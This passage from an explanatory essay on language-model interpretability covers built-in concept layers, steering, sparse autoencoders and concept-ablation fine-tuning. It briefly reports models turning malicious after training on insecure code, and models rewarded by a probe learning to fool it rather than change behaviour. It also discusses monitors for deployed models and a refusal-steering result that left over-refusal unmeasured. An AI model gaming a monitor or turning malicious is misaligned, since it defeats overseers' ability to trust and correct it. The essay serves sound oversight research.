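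This is good evidence that people can understand the names, though the software had an advantage because it had seen the original tags. But the word lists came from labelled documents, so the results would have been the same if the company had never trained Steerling-8B, and they aren't evidence about what happens inside it.

### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues tested how much the concept layer worsens predictions by training smaller models with and without it, both as diffusion models and as ordinary ones that write one word after another. They found that the layer slightly changed how quickly predictions improved with more computing power, and concluded that the loss in quality is small and doesn't grow with scale. The layer's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

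Larger training runs also improved the concepts. The models detected them more accurately, relied less on the residual and had vectors that matched the concepts' names better. The researchers used the small diffusion models to predict that Steerling-8B would score 3.87 out of 5 for matching names, close to its actual score of 3.77. Their predictions for much larger models are less certain. One curve levels off at 3.92 and another at 5, so the match might stay about as good as it is now or become almost perfect.

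The claim about the layer's effect on performance also needs a larger test. The biggest models that the researchers trained without the layer used less than a hundredth of Steerling-8B's computing power. Nobody has trained a model of Steerling-8B's size on the same data without the layer, so the best available comparison is with other companies' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B.

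| Model | Before instruction training (average of 7 tests) | After instruction training (average of 6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about six points below the average of its competitors (including Gemma 7B, which scored 60.4). Afterwards it was about 12 points behind the five that remained. Some of this gap is unrelated to concepts, because the researchers gave the model too little mathematics and code at first, and for much of its training they blanked out so many words that its general knowledge got worse. The competitors were also all small models from 2023 to 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a concept layer would lower the scores of a leading model of late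 2026.

### Steering by concept

*Steering* means changing a model's internal state while it writes, instead of changing the prompt or the weights. To make Steerling-8B write about tenancy law, a developer adds a multiple of that concept's vector to the internal state:

*h*′ = *h* + *γ* × (concept vector).

A larger *γ* has a stronger effect. The developer adds the vector in several layers before the concept layer so that the rest of the network can adapt to it.

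Suppressing a concept by subtracting its vector from the sum has side effects, because each vector raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract a concept's effect only from the words it promotes.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested steering towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Madsen and colleagues later ran a different test with 72 concepts and compared steering with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. In both tests, Mistral Small rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality), which is low if either rating is low.

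| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | No steering | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.03 |
| Nguyen | Steering | 0.78 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Madsen and colleagues, earlier version of the model | No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Madsen and colleagues, earlier version of the model | Concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Madsen and colleagues, earlier version of the model | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
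| Madsen and colleagues, after further training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly works, but it made the text worse, and in the earlier version about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered. To make the model respond, they then added concept vectors during training and rewarded it for using words typical of each concept. Even then, steering did only about as well as a prompt had in the earlier version. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared many ways of steering ordinary language models and likewise found that prompting worked best.

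A prompt is less useful when the person writing it wants harmful advice. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs suppressed the concepts involved in harmful answers or replaced the model's pattern of active concepts with the one for "I cannot help with that". This reduced the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 80% to 29%. But the company did not report how many harmless requests the model also refused. A model that refuses everything would score 0%, so the result doesn't show that steering can separate dangerous questions from similar innocent ones.

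### What happens before the sum

Before the model calculates its sum, 32 layers determine which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand this part. Suppose a bank used such a model to assess loan applications, and an early layer inferred an applicant's nationality from her surname and made the concept "risk of default" more active. The sum would correctly show that "risk of default" made the word "refuse" more likely, but not that her surname contributed. On a scorecard, by contrast, a clerk can trace a count of two late payments to the two bills.

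Most of the concepts are topics, such as tenancy law. Knowing that the tenancy law concept was active helps explain why the model wrote about deposits, but not why its advice about them was wrong.

People can choose a concept more directly if they need only one or two. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) reserved a place for "red" in tiny networks that learned to reproduce colours. They used labels for only about 83 of 96,064 training examples. When they deleted that part of a trained network, it could no longer reproduce red, but it also lost cyan, probably because cyan is the opposite of red and sat at the other end of the same scale. A second design, trained to keep all other colours away from the reserved place, solved the problem. The method would be a natural way to handle a few dangerous subjects in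 a language model, but it still needs to be tested on text, and "red" is a much simpler idea than "advice on making a weapon".

### Finding concepts in an ordinary model

The second approach usually begins with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that *AnyBottle* used to find concepts in image networks. For a language model, researchers train it to rebuild each internal state from a few patterns:

*h* ≈ *d*₀ + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ.

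Each *d* is a fixed vector and each *a* shows how active it is. Training minimises

(size of the error in *h*)² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ),

where no *a* can be negative. The second term makes it costly to use many patterns at once, so most of the *a*s are zero for any given word. A person or a language model then reads the passages in which a pattern was most active and suggests a name.

In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. So at least some of these patterns affect what a model writes, and researchers didn't have to list them beforehand to find them.

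But the list depends partly on chance. Madsen and colleagues cite recent work in which autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points found different patterns. They also cite evidence that autoencoders with random parts did as well on some standard tests as fully trained ones. Guide Labs sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress these problems, but we would expect the first given Breiman's Rashomon effect. If two lists rebuild the internal states equally well, an auditor has no obvious reason to prefer one list's names over the other's.

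### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Developers can also use such patterns to control further training. When they train a language model to write insecure computer code, it sometimes starts giving malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent this without changing the training examples. They looked for patterns connected with the unwanted behaviour and removed them from the model's internal state throughout the extra training:

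*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*,

where *d* is the pattern's vector, scaled to length 1. If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), for instance, *h*′ is (0, 4). While the pattern is missing, the model can't use it to do better on the training examples, so training has less reason to strengthen it. Afterwards the researchers let the model run normally. This made malicious answers about ten times rarer, and the model learned the coding task just as well.

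The company Goodfire wants to make this kind of choice for every training example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this *intentional design* and illustrates it with a text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the resulting change to the model into named parts, including some for mathematics, some for pirate speech and one for sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the rest.

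Goodfire says that deleting the pirate part from each change doesn't work for long, because the examples still reward pirate speech and training produces it another way. A lender has the same problem when it deletes a variable and related variables take its place. *Preventative steering*, a method that Goodfire cites as an inspiration, instead adds the unwanted pattern during training. The model then talks like a pirate without any change to its weights, and the developer stops adding the pattern when training ends.

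Similar problems arise when developers reward a model according to a probe that reads its internal state. The model may learn to change what the probe reads instead of changing its behaviour. Goodfire avoided this when training a model to make fewer false statements by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could change the copy's internal states only by writing different text. The company reports that this reduced false statements over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

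Goodfire says its methods so far control only fairly simple behaviour. The methods also don't settle who chooses the concepts. A person can't review every change from billions of examples, so the company imagines a language model reviewing them according to written principles. Software would then choose the concepts in both approaches, although people would at least have written the principles.

### How the laboratories judge their progress

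Google DeepMind became less optimistic about sparse autoencoders in 2025. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared ways to detect harmful requests, including kinds not in the training data. Probes trained directly on the model's internal state did better than detectors built from an autoencoder's patterns. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several.

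This result is more encouraging for human control than the title suggests. To train a probe, people have to decide what counts as a harmful request and label examples, much as they define a concept for a bottleneck. Their definition worked better than patterns the autoencoder found by itself. But as with race in X-rays, finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026, in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would turn to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. According to the update, Anthropic was basing monitors for its deployed models on these translation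 tools, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An overseer can learn a lot from a rough translation, but would need something more reliable to be sure that a model had not used a forbidden feature.

### The five controls again

| Control | Concepts built in, as in Steerling-8B | Concepts found in an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Developers can suppress a named concept, but unknown concepts and the residual may carry the same information | Developers can remove a pattern during further training, but the model may learn another route |
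| Define | Possible before training, though software defined nearly all of Steerling-8B's concepts | Possible for a probe, through labelled examples, but not for an autoencoder's patterns |
| Constrain | Developers could cap a concept's contribution to a word exactly, but not its effect on the whole answer | Developers can strengthen or weaken a pattern and test what happens |
| Read | Anyone with access can list the contributions to each word, but not why a concept was active | People can read suggested names, which may differ between autoencoders |
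| Correct | Users can change a concept's value for one answer, but often can't know the right value | The same |

Building concepts into a model gives people more of the *read* control, because the concepts are named before training and their contributions add up. Searching an ordinary model is more practical for *exclude*, because developers can search a model they already have and need to find only the concept that worries them. With either method, they have to test whether the exclusion worked, as they do after filtering training data.

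*Correct* remains the weakest. A loan officer can check "two late payments" against the bank's records and find that the right number is one. But if the concept "tenancy law" has an activity of 0.6 when a model writes the word "deposit", no record shows whether it should have been 0.4. The user can still change the number and see whether the answer improves, but it is usually easier to correct the answer directly.
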